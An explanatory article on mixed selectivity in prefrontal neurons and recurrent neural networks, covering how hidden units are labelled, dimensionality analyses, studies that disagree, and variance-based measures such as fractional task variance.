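# Mixed selectivity in trained recurrent networks and the labelling of hidden units

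## Selective neurons, recurrent networks and functional labels

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on several features of a task at once, such as which picture an animal has just seen and what the animal must do with it. Neuroscientists know this property best from the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports planning and working memory (holding something in mind for a few seconds). Recurrent neural networks are artificial networks whose units feed back into one another, which lets them carry information forward in time. They can learn the same laboratory tasks as monkeys, and researchers use them to model what prefrontal neurons might do. They are also much easier to study than a brain, since a researcher can record the activity of every unit at every moment and switch any unit off.

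That access makes it tempting to give units functional labels, which are statements that a given unit has a given job. Suppose a network has learned to remember which of two cues, A or B, appeared at the start of a trial, and one of its hidden units (the elements of its internal state) is active whenever the cue was A and nearly silent whenever it was B. Whether "cue A unit" is a suitable label depends on what else the unit responds to and whether the network uses it. The review *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) explains that neuroscientists have become wary of such labels for real neurons because most of the neurons they record respond to random-looking mixtures of variables, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron has a clear role.

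### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Give the network two tasks instead of one. Either cue can appear in either task, which makes four conditions. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, classify a neuron by asking whether its activity reflects more than one independent variable and, if so, whether a weighted sum of those variables accounts for it. A neuron that reflects one variable has pure selectivity. If it reflects several and a sum accounts for them, its selectivity is linear mixed, and if no sum does, nonlinear mixed. Three invented units show the difference:

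| Unit | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | Mean for A / B | Mean for task 1 / 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (cue) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 / 2 | 6 / 6 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 8.5 / 3.5 | 7.5 / 4.5 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 16 |

The linear mixed unit's response is 2, plus 5 if the cue was A, plus 3 if the task is task 1. The last row can't be written as a sum of this form.

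The nonlinear unit's mean response is 6 for each cue and 6 for each task, so a researcher who compares only these means will call it unselective, even though its activity varies between 2 and 10. The interaction in the last column shows its selectivity. Let $r_{11}$ be the response to cue A in task 1, $r_{12}$ the response to cue A in task 2, and so on. The interaction is then $r_{11} - r_{12} - r_{21} + r_{22}$, which is the effect of the cue in task 1 minus its effect in task 2. This is 5 − 5 = 0 for the linear unit and 8 − (−8) = 16 for the nonlinear unit. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity in the same way, as a significant interaction in an analysis of variance.

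The nonlinear row is an extreme case. In a milder case, a unit's activity is 10 for cue A in task 1, but 2 in every other condition. Its mean activity is 6 for cue A and 2 for cue B, a large enough difference to label it a "cue A unit", even though its activity in task 2 is the same for both cues.

A network needs nonlinear mixed units to produce some outputs. Suppose an output should switch on for cue A in task 1 and for cue B in task 2, and stay off otherwise. The output compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold. The sum must be above the threshold in those two conditions and below it in the other two, so its interaction must be positive. Pure and linear mixed units have zero interaction, and so does any weighted sum of them. No number of these units can therefore produce the output, but adding a single nonlinear mixed unit is enough.

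Tye and colleagues illustrate this geometrically by plotting the activity of three neurons on three axes, with one point for each of four conditions. If the neurons are all pure or linear mixed, the points lie in a plane, and the dimensionality (the smallest number of axes needed to place all the points) is two. If one neuron is nonlinear mixed, the points form a tetrahedron with dimensionality three, and a plane can separate any grouping of the four. A network that has learned this sort of task must therefore contain some nonlinear mixed units, although it may have only the few combinations that its task requires. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* reports linear mixing in some prefrontal neurons, which combine location and reward with little sign of interaction.

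Whether a unit is pure or mixed depends on the variables that the researcher has chosen. Suppose that cue A is the right cue for task 1 and cue B the right cue for task 2. The nonlinear unit in the table then signals "the cue fits the task", and it is pure for that variable. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, analyse a binary unit of this type and conclude that it represents the combination of the two variables but neither variable itself. Some measures of selectivity have a choice of variables built in. The index of nonlinearity in *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, for example, is zero both for neurons that add up the categories of a sample and a test stimulus and for neurons that respond only to whether the two match.

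I doubt there is a neutral way to pick the variables.

 

Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, point out that the word "variable" is loosely defined. People tend to call a neuron selective if it encodes position, even though position has x and y components, but mixed if it encodes position and context. Whether a neuron counts as "pure" always depends on which list of variables is used.

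### The network

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, use a typical design, with 256 hidden units in their main examples. The vector $h(t)$ holds the activity of every hidden unit at time $t$ and changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = -h(t) + \sigma\big(W_{rec}\,h(t) + W_{in}\,u(t) + b_{in} + \xi(t)\big)$$

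Here $u(t)$ is the input, $W_{in}$ holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, $W_{rec}$ holds the weights among the hidden units, $b_{in}$ is a constant bias for each unit and $\xi(t)$ is noise. The function $\sigma$ is the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its activity. A computer runs the equation in small steps:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\sigma\big(W_{rec}\,h_{t-1} + W_{in}\,u_t + b_{in} + \xi_t\big)$$

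where $\alpha$ is the step length divided by the time constant $\tau$. With steps of 20 milliseconds and a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds, the value used in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Left to itself, then, a unit loses a fifth of any trace of the cue at every step, and after one second about 0.001% remains. If the network still remembers the cue at that point, the recurrent weights have kept the memory alive, and they do so by passing activity between units. This is an early reason for caution about saying that one unit "stores" anything.

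Driscoll and colleagues' networks receive 20 input numbers. One is a fixation signal, which cues the network to withhold its response. Four describe up to two stimuli, each a direction on a circle given by its sine and cosine. The other 15 are rule inputs, one per task, and only the one for the current task is on. A linear readout, $z(t) = W_{out}\,h(t) + b_{out}$, turns the hidden activity into three output numbers. One indicates whether the network is responding, and the other two give the sine and cosine of the response direction.

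Training starts from weights that cannot do the task. The computer runs a batch of trials, measures the squared difference between the output and the correct output, and works backwards through the time steps to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error (backpropagation through time). It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error (gradient descent), and repeats the process. Driscoll and colleagues also penalize large weights and large activity, but nothing in the procedure specifies what any particular hidden unit should respond to. Nobody assigned the unit in the opening example to cue A, so its label can't be checked against a design.

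The softplus activation function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is a smooth curve that is always positive, close to zero for very negative input (0.05 at −3) and close to $x$ for large positive input (3.05 at 3). ReLU (rectified linear unit) has a similar shape with a sharp corner at zero, returning $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. A tanh unit affects its neighbours as strongly at −1 as at +1, but with the opposite sign. "Active after cue A" is therefore an odd description of a unit that is at +1 after cue A and −1 after cue B, because it signals B just as strongly.

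The activation function also produces nonlinear mixing. If a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 for cue A and another input of 1 for task 1, and has no bias, its activity in the table's four conditions is 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is linear mixed selectivity. Changing only the bias, to −1, makes the activity 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction rises from 0 to 1. The table's nonlinear unit needs one more stage, because an activation function that never decreases cannot produce that pattern from a sum of cue and task inputs. A recurrent network gets another stage at every time step.

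### Two standard tasks

In a delayed-response task the network has to hold a direction in memory. Driscoll and colleagues' version, MemoryPro, has four periods:

1. Context. The fixation signal and the rule input are on, and there is no stimulus.
2. Stimulus. A direction appears, say 90°.
3. Memory. The stimulus disappears. The inputs are now exactly what they were in the context period, so only the hidden units' activity can carry the direction.
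4. Response. The fixation signal goes off and the network must output 90°.

In MemoryPro, the correct response is always in the same direction as the stimulus, so a unit that stays active through the memory period after a 90° stimulus could be storing the cue or preparing the response. More MemoryPro data cannot settle which. Driscoll and colleagues also train networks on MemoryAnti, in which the correct response is in the opposite direction. There, a unit that stores the cue should still be active after a 90° stimulus, while a unit that prepares the 90° response should be active after a 270° stimulus.

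In the context-dependent decision task, the network must ignore part of its input. In the monkey version, the animal watches moving coloured dots and must judge either their motion or their colour. In the network version, a rule input indicates which of two channels, motion or colour, is relevant. Two stimuli then appear together in different directions, each present in both channels, with slightly different strengths. The network has to accumulate the noisy evidence in the relevant channel and, when the fixation signal turns off, respond in the direction of the stimulus that was stronger in that channel. If one stimulus is stronger in motion and the other in colour, the correct response depends on the rule.

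The effect of the motion evidence on the correct answer therefore depends on the rule, which is an interaction of the kind in the table. A network can also score well above chance without selecting the relevant channel. If it ignores the rule and adds the two channels, it is right whenever they agree and about half the time when they conflict, which gives an accuracy of about 75% if agreement and conflict are equally common.

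### Three claims in one label

"Cue A unit" can mean that the unit responds to the cue, that it responds only to the cue, or that the network needs the unit to remember the cue. People easily confuse these meanings, but each requires different evidence. Pohl and colleagues provide measures that distinguish them.

Pohl and colleagues call a unit's response to the cue sensitivity, and define it as the share of the uncertainty about the cue that disappears once one knows the unit's activity. In symbols it is $I(s;r)/H(s)$, where $s$ is the cue, $r$ the response, $H$ the uncertainty (entropy) and $I$ the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. To establish sensitivity, a researcher varies the cue and records the unit's activity, while also varying anything that normally goes along with the cue. In Pohl and colleagues' example, all the ripe apples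 in an experiment were red, so a brain response to their colour seemed to track ripeness. Stimulus and response go together in the same way in MemoryPro, so a unit that seems to track one may be tracking the other.

The claim that a unit responds only to the cue is much stronger. Specificity is one way to measure this, and it divides the same mutual information by the uncertainty about the response, $I(s;r)/H(r)$. If the four conditions are equally frequent and there is no noise, the activity of the table's linear mixed unit identifies the cue without error, so its sensitivity to the cue is 1. Its specificity is only 0.5, because half of the uncertainty about its response comes from the task. The label "cue unit" is therefore accurate but incomplete. The table's nonlinear unit has a sensitivity of 0 to the cue, which rises to 1 once the task is known.

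The evidence that a neuron responds to only one variable is never complete, because the claim also covers variables that nobody has tested. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons that experimenters have tested on too few variables. A label can also be too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores that researchers use to grade labels by deliberately introducing each kind of error, which should lower a sound score.

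The third claim is about use, which even a complete recording cannot establish. A hidden unit could receive a clean copy of cue A but have outgoing weights that are all close to zero. It would pass every test of sensitivity and specificity, yet the network would work just as well without it. Pohl and colleagues make the same argument about brain areas into which a signal spills over without having any effect there. They hold that use implies causation, and that the strongest evidence comes from intervening on the response directly. In a network, that usually means silencing the unit by setting its activity to zero, then testing what the network can no longer do. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) ranks neurons in language models by how much information their activity carries about the type of input and, separately, by how much silencing them lowers the probability of the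 correct answer. The two rankings can disagree.

Silencing a unit can impair memory for a cue even if the unit's activity never varies with that cue, because its steady activity may keep other units in their working range. Impairment alone therefore does not show that the unit held the memory. A lack of impairment does not show that the unit played no role, because other units may carry the same information, a problem that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raised about silencing units one at a time. In image classifiers, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) accepted that a unit's selectivity for a class of images is a poor guide to how far overall accuracy falls without it, but found that selectivity predicts the loss on particular classes reasonably well. The relevant measure when silencing a cue A unit is therefore how well the network remembers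 cue A.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, want a stricter standard, the double dissociation, in which silencing one part harms function A and spares B, and silencing another part does the reverse. They regard selectivity as a stand-in for that test. They also object to the common inference that a computation has no separable parts if no single unit is specialised, since the parts may be combinations of units. All three claims can be false of a unit but true of some weighted combination that includes it.

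## What recordings from prefrontal cortex show

For decades, neuroscientists tended to set mixed neurons aside because they could not interpret them. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued that the mixing is useful. They reanalysed recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had learned to remember sequences of pictures.

On each trial the monkey saw one object, waited through a short delay, saw a second object and waited again. It had to remember both objects and their order. In recognition blocks, the monkey then saw a test sequence and released a bar if it matched the original sequence. In recall blocks, three objects appeared together and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

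Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to object C as the first cue, but more strongly in recognition than in recall. Another responded mostly to objects A and D as the second cue, and only in recall trials that had begun with object C. Object A is the second cue in six of the 24 conditions, and the label "second cue A neuron" would fit this neuron in only one of them.

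### Decoding a variable without average selectivity

A neuron usually counts as selective for the task if its mean response over all recognition trials differs from its mean over all recall trials. Rigotti and colleagues asked what information the population would still carry if no neuron passed this test. They added noise to each neuron's responses to make its two means equal, but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Then they trained a decoder to read the task from the whole population, and did the same for the first and second cues.

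With the original responses, accuracy peaked close to 100% for all three variables. After noise was added, the decoder could still identify all three, and accuracy rose with the number of neurons. Subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response instead gave similar results.

For example, suppose that after the first object a neuron's activity in recognition is 8 for A, B and C and 0 for D, while in recall it is 6 for every object. Its average is 6 in both tasks, so the usual test finds no difference between them. But the rule "above 7 means recognition" is right in seven of the eight conditions. No threshold could be right in all eight, because the two averages would then have to differ. The same limit applies to any weighted sum of such neurons, but with 24 conditions the sum has to be wrong in only one.

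Before the first object appears, each task has only one condition, so equal averages mean equal responses, and the task cannot be decoded from them. Consistent with this, Rigotti and colleagues found that accuracy in decoding the task started at chance and rose towards its original level as the monkey had more objects to remember.

### Counting what a readout can do

Dimensionality is hard to measure in real neurons because noise scatters the points in every direction, so counting the axes directly would give too high a number. Rigotti and colleagues instead used a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activity with a threshold. Such a readout can sort four points into two groups in all 16 possible ways if the points form a tetrahedron, but in at most 14 if they lie in a plane. More dimensions allow more classifications, so the number of classifications can serve as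 a measure of dimensionality.

With $c$ conditions there are $2^c$ possible classifications, which is 16,777,216 for 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues trained readouts on some trials and tested them on others to estimate how many of these classifications the population supports. Noise does not help a readout here, because it doesn't repeat from one trial to the next. If $N_c$ is the number of classifications that work, then for a large enough population the dimensionality is

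$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

The tetrahedron needs only three axes, but this formula gives it a dimensionality of 4 because the readout's threshold acts as a fourth axis.

In the delay after the first object, the estimated dimensionality reached 8, the maximum for eight conditions. In the delay after the second object, it reached 24, again the maximum. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same noise level gave fewer than 8 dimensions in that second delay. This is about the number expected from simple geometry, since four first cues need three axes, four second cues need three more, and two tasks need one. The real neurons therefore supported several orders of magnitude more classifications than the simulated ones, an advantage that Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) attribute to mixed selectivity.

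The figure of 24 is partly an extrapolation. The estimate grew with the number of neurons, and Rigotti and colleagues went beyond 237 neurons by resampling. They relabelled the objects for a recorded neuron, so that its responses to A, B, C and D became responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this did not add artificial dimensions. The method assumes that the brain contains other neurons with the same pattern of responses to different objects, which seems reasonable for arbitrary pictures. They also combined neurons from separate sessions as if they had recorded them simultaneously.

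High dimensionality does not by itself rule out simple labels. A population in which each neuron responded to exactly one of the 24 conditions would also reach a dimensionality of 24, and every neuron could have a precise label, such as "C then A, in recall". Rigotti and colleagues found instead that most of the recorded neurons responded in many conditions, and that the most specific ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

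### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

If the mixing matters for behaviour, it should differ between trials the monkey gets right and trials it gets wrong. Only the recall task had enough errors to test this, so the analysis covered 12 conditions and 121 neurons. The dimensionality of the neural activity was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

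A decoder trained on correct trials identified both cue objects just as well on trials where the monkeys made errors. The drop in dimensionality on error trials remained when Rigotti and colleagues removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but almost disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part. So the neurons still encoded each cue on error trials, but their nonlinear mixing of the cues weakened.

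A neuron can still fit a label like "stores the first cue" when the monkey fails the task, which is a problem for such labels. However, the link between disturbed mixing and errors is only a correlation. A lapse of attention, for instance, could disturb the mixing and separately cause the error. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that inputs unrelated to the task may interfere on error trials, and that neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity are more sensitive to this interference than neurons with pure selectivity.

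### A study that found little mixing

Other laboratories have found much less nonlinear mixing. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded 404 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and 654 in the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that is active in many of the same tasks. Each monkey saw a white square, remembered its location for three seconds and then saw a second square. It kept its eyes on the centre of the screen if the locations matched and looked at the second square if they differed.

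Dang and colleagues tested each neuron for an interaction with an analysis of variance. Their main question was whether a neuron's preference for certain locations changed between the first square (the cue period) and a matching second square (the match period). They ran similar tests on two other pairs of variables:

| Variables tested for an interaction | Prefrontal neurons | Parietal neurons |
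|---|---|---|
| Location, and cue or match period | 8.7% (35 of 404) | 4.4% (29 of 654) |
| Location, and cue or delay period | 11.5% of 362 | 5.7% of 624 |
| Location, and whether the monkey got a reward | near chance | near chance |

The true proportions are even smaller, because about 5% of neurons should pass the test by chance at the significance level that Dang and colleagues used. That is about 20 of the 404 prefrontal neurons and 33 of the 654 parietal ones. In the first row, the prefrontal count is higher than this, but the parietal count is not. Prefrontal cortex still had more nonlinear mixing than parietal cortex when Dang and colleagues compared samples with equal overall selectivity.

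Dang and colleagues also found no drop in mixed selectivity on error trials. The F ratio, which measures the strength of the interaction, averaged 0.95 in prefrontal neurons on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. But noise alone gives an F ratio of about 1, so there was hardly any measurable mixing that could have dropped. They make a similar point, and add that they had fewer error trials than correct ones. I don't think this is strong evidence against the drop that Rigotti and colleagues found.

 

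The choice of statistical test probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. An analysis of variance on a single neuron misses interactions that are too weak to stand out from the noise, whereas a readout can add up weak interactions across hundreds of neurons. But Rigotti and colleagues also found nonlinear mixing in a large proportion of single neurons, so the choice of test can't explain all of the difference.

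The choice of variables seems more important. In Dang and colleagues' task, the correct response depends on whether the two squares appear at the same location, which is an interaction between the first location and the second. Their analysis could not test for this interaction because they left out the non-matching trials, in which the second square always appeared at the same reference location. In the remaining trials, the two locations were identical. A neuron that fires whenever the second square matches the first, wherever it is, has nonlinear mixed selectivity for the two locations. In this analysis, however, it counts as pure because it is more active in the match period than in the cue period, regardless of location.

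*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder, 2024) provides a real example of this ambiguity. Two monkeys saw two displays of dots and judged whether both had the same number. A coloured cue then told them whether to report that judgment by holding or releasing a bar, so they could not plan the movement in advance. Of 691 prefrontal neurons, 117 were selective for the decision, and 68 of those (58%) were selective for nothing else tested. These 68 neurons count as pure if the decision is on the list of variables, and as nonlinear mixed if the list contains only the two numbers.

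Nonlinear mixing also appears when monkeys switch between whole tasks. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region involved in attention and eye movements, while two monkeys did two attention tasks and one memory task in the same session. They found that the current task changed how the neurons represented position. Much of their data came from electrodes that pick up several neurons at once, but pooling alone should not have created this result, because adding up neurons that each respond only to task or only to position produces no interaction between the two.

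Training may also affect mixed selectivity, though the direction is unclear. Dang and colleagues' laboratory found that nonlinear mixing emerged in another group of monkeys after they learned working-memory tasks for the first time. Recordings published in June 2026 were made while macaques learned an exclusive-or rule, in which the correct response depends on a combination of two features. Their prefrontal activity was high-dimensional and randomly mixed at first, then became low-dimensional and selective for the rule. The number of mixed neurons found may therefore depend on how far the animal's training has progressed.

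### Discrete types or a continuum

Neurons with mixed selectivity could still fall into types. If every neuron in a region combined the task variables in one of five ways, a researcher could describe those five ways and label each neuron with its type. If the combinations vary continuously from neuron to neuron, any border between types is arbitrary. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues call these possibilities categorical and category-free mixed selectivity in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. They note that it remains unclear how best to design experiments and analyses that test for and characterise mixed selectivity.

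In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. A consortium of laboratories had recorded the neurons while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on each of eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward and whisker movement. These eight numbers define a point for each neuron in an eight-dimensional space, where neurons of distinct types should form separate clouds.

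An algorithm that looks for clusters will find some in almost any data, so Posani and colleagues needed a comparison:

1. They divided the neurons of a region into clusters and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when neurons are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one.
2. They generated artificial neurons from a single cloud (a Gaussian distribution) with the same averages and the same correlations between variables as the real ones.
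3. They clustered the artificial neurons in the same way, many times, and checked whether the real score was higher than the artificial scores.

Only three regions passed, all of them primary sensory areas, for vision, hearing and touch. Clustering became weaker further up the hierarchy from sensory to cognitive areas, with a correlation of −0.63. One prefrontal area appeared to have clusters, but its score was no higher than the artificial neurons' scores. Pooling neurons from several regions made clusters appear in some other parts of the cortex, but not in the prefrontal regions.

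The test has limits. The model behind the profiles explained only about 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity on average, and the mice did a single, fairly simple task. A region can also fail the test because it has too few usable neurons to reveal its clusters, although Posani and colleagues left out regions with fewer than 50. *Nature* published a later version of the study in July 2026, and Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) reported it as evidence that most neurons are generalists. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study, calls specialists "the exceptions" in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

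There is also good evidence that neurons fall into types. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) examined about 20,000 neurons from a frontal area of the mouse brain that helps to plan licking movements. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited and then licked left or right. The study tested whether the neurons' response profiles formed a continuum or a fixed set of prototypes, and found profiles that recurred across neurons. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) described each neuron in medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex by its responses in four types of trial and four periods of the task. In both regions, the profiles clearly differed from the single random cloud that fully random mixing would produce.

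Older studies also reported specialised neurons, such as rat prefrontal neurons tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, another senior author of the Posani study, argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that such studies typically used a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of stimuli. That objection is weak against the study of 20,000 neurons, which used probes that recorded 23 to 43 neurons at a time.

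Some of the disagreement may come from what each study included in a neuron's profile. Both of the studies that found structure in frontal cortex included the timing of a neuron's activity, for example whether it was active during the stimulus or late in the delay. Posani and colleagues' main analysis added up each variable's effect over the whole trial, which can make two neurons that respond to the same variable at different moments look alike. When they included timing, clustering still declined along the hierarchy, so timing is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The studies also differ in their tasks and the regions they recorded, and a departure from a random cloud is weaker evidence of clustering than a set of well-separated types.

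*Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2024) found that neighbouring prefrontal neurons in monkeys tend to have similar selectivity, even in untrained animals. This is evidence of order, but it doesn't establish whether the neurons fall into distinct types or vary along a continuum, because neighbours could be similar in either case.

Researchers also use "dimensionality" for different quantities, so neural activity can be high-dimensional and low-dimensional at once, as an essay in The Transmitter points out. The participation ratio, a common measure, describes how evenly the variation is spread over the axes. If one axis carries 90% of the variation and nine others share the remaining 10% equally, the participation ratio is about 1.2, even though the activity spans ten axes. A readout may still be able to use the nine weak axes if the noise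 is low enough.

Posani and colleagues used both kinds of measure. The participation ratio was lower in primary sensory areas than in cognitive ones, while the share of classifications that a linear readout could perform was above 90% of the maximum in every area. They also explain why clustered populations tend to have low participation ratios. If all neurons fall into $k$ perfect clusters, those within a cluster respond identically, so the population has at most $k$ dimensions however many neurons it contains. Barrett and Miller (2026) emphasise the opposite tendency to the one Rigotti and colleagues described, arguing that the cortex compresses sensory signals into fewer dimensions. The two accounts are compatible if the cortex discards sensory detail but combines the remaining task variables in many ways.

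### What this means for labelling a neuron

In The Transmitter, Fusi advised other researchers, "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons." Rigotti and colleagues' results give a specific reason for caution, even about negative labels. Researchers would normally label a neuron "not selective for task" if its average response is the same in both tasks, yet they can decode the task almost perfectly from a population of such neurons. To justify the label, they have to look at the neuron's responses in the individual conditions.

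Positive labels can still be accurate. Viswanathan and colleagues had good grounds for labelling some cells decision neurons, at least for the variables in their experiment. But the recordings rule out the assumption that most prefrontal neurons have a label of this kind. For many of them, an accurate description would be a list of responses to 24 conditions, and it might change with a new task.

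None of these studies silenced the neurons they described, so they don't show which mixed responses the brain uses. They also don't show where the mixing comes from. Neurons that receive random connections from the rest of the brain will show mixed selectivity without any learning, and in that case a neuron's particular mixture would be an accident of its wiring. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea on recordings from a similar two-picture task. Random connections explained only part of the mixing. A model matched the real neurons more closely when its connections also changed according to a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

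In a trained network, a researcher can compare the same units before and after learning and measure all of them in every condition without resampling.

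## How to measure what a hidden unit responds to

A researcher who wants to label the units of a trained network first has to measure their responses. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the conditions to test.
2. Run the network on each condition without noise.
3. Record every unit at every time step.
4. Fit a model with main effects and interactions to each unit's activity.
5. Compute each unit's task variance, then compare pairs of tasks with the fractional task variance (FTV).

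### Recording every unit

The conditions should cover the full range of stimuli and every combination of the variables that might matter. In the delayed-response tasks, Driscoll and colleagues present directions from all around the circle. In the decision tasks, they also vary coherence (how much stronger one stimulus is than the other) from 0.005 to 0.2.

Researchers usually train networks with noise but switch it off for the measurement. If every run also starts in the same state, runs of the same condition produce identical activity, so one run per condition is enough. Measuring neurons requires repeated trials because their activity varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus doesn't. Dang and colleagues tested for an interaction between location and task period only in neurons with at least six match trials for each location.

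The lengths of the task periods often vary at random during training. Keeping them constant makes the time steps of different runs line up. Recording 256 units for 100 time steps in 36 conditions produces 921,600 activity values, which the last two steps of the procedure reduce to a few numbers per unit.

### Main effects and interactions

Take one unit at one time step, and the four conditions that two cues and two tasks make. The unit's activity for cue $c$ in task $t$ is a sum of four parts:

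$$r_{ct} = m + a_c + b_t + i_{ct}$$

Here $m$ is the unit's mean over all four conditions. The main effect of the cue, $a_c$, is the unit's mean for cue $c$ minus $m$, and $b_t$ is the same thing for the task. The interaction, $i_{ct}$, is whatever remains. If the four conditions are equally common, the variances of the last three parts add up to the unit's total variance, so each part has a percentage share:

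| Activity (A1, A2, B1, B2) | Cue | Task | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 5, 2 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 10, 2, 2, 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, the cue accounts for just a third of the variance, so "cue A unit" would be a poor label.

With noisy recordings, an analysis of variance compares each effect with the trial-to-trial noise and gives a p-value. This test doesn't work for a noise-free network, because its responses don't vary between repeats of the same trial. Even an interaction of 0.001 is real, so the researcher has to decide how large an effect must be to count.

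Researchers also use different rules to label neurons from these effects. Dang and colleagues call a neuron nonlinear mixed whenever its interaction is significant. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* first fits the main effects alone, and considers a neuron for mixed selectivity only if both are significant. A neuron with the pattern 10, 2, 2, 10 has no main effects, so this rule would exclude it. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* labels neurons with this pattern "pure", because they respond to whether two stimuli match.

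Studies also classify linear mixing differently. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* counts neurons with effects of both location and task period, but no interaction between them, as "pure working memory" cells. Dang and colleagues would call the same neurons linear mixed. Two studies can therefore report very different percentages of mixed neurons from identical data.

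### Task variance and FTV

A table of main effects becomes unwieldy for a network that does 15 tasks, especially as the tasks don't all have the same variables. Task variance is a simpler summary, which measures how much a unit's activity varies across the stimulus conditions of one task. For unit $i$ and task $A$ it is

$$TV_i(A) = \Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t) - \bar{r}_i(t)\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

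where $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ in condition $j$, $\bar{r}_i(t)$ is its mean over all conditions at that time, and the angle brackets mean an average over conditions and time steps. The average leaves out the period before the first stimulus.

Suppose task A has two possible stimuli, and a unit's activity is 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. The mean is 0.5 and each value is 0.3 away from it, so the task variance is 0.3² = 0.09. In task B the unit's activity is 0.6 or 0.4, which gives a task variance of 0.01.

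FTV compares the two:

$$FTV(A,B) = \frac{TV(A) - TV(B)}{TV(A) + TV(B)}$$

The index is +1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for a unit that varies only in task B, and 0 for a unit that varies equally in both. The example unit scores (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.8, and "task A unit" seems a reasonable label.

A nearly silent unit might have activity of 0.08 or 0.02 in task A and 0.06 or 0.04 in task B. Its task variances are then 0.0009 and 0.0001, so its FTV is also 0.8. FTV depends only on the ratio of the two variances, which is nine to one for both units.

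The label "task A unit" may not hold when a third task is tested. If the first unit has a task variance of 0.2 in task C, then FTV(A,C) is (0.09 − 0.2) / (0.09 + 0.2), or about −0.38, because its task variance is more than twice as high in task C as in task A. The unit seemed specific to task A only because the researcher had tested just tasks A and B.

### Choices that create or hide a label

Researchers can exclude nearly silent units by setting a threshold on summed task variance. A threshold of 0.001 would narrowly exclude the silent unit above and keep the active one. But a threshold can also remove a quiet unit that matters, because small activity does not always mean a small effect. In a ReLU network, a researcher can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten. Every other unit then receives the same input and the network behaves identically,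 but the unit's task variance falls by a factor of 100. Penalties on large weights make such extreme cases less likely without ruling them out.

Driscoll and colleagues normalise each unit's variances by dividing them by the largest one, so units with the same pattern look alike however large those variances are. This helps to find groups of similar units, but it can make a nearly silent unit look as strong as any other. The result also depends on the set of tasks. With tasks A and B alone, the active unit's normalised variances are 1 and 0.11. With task C included, they are 0.45, 0.05 and 1, so the unit's peak moves from task A to task C.

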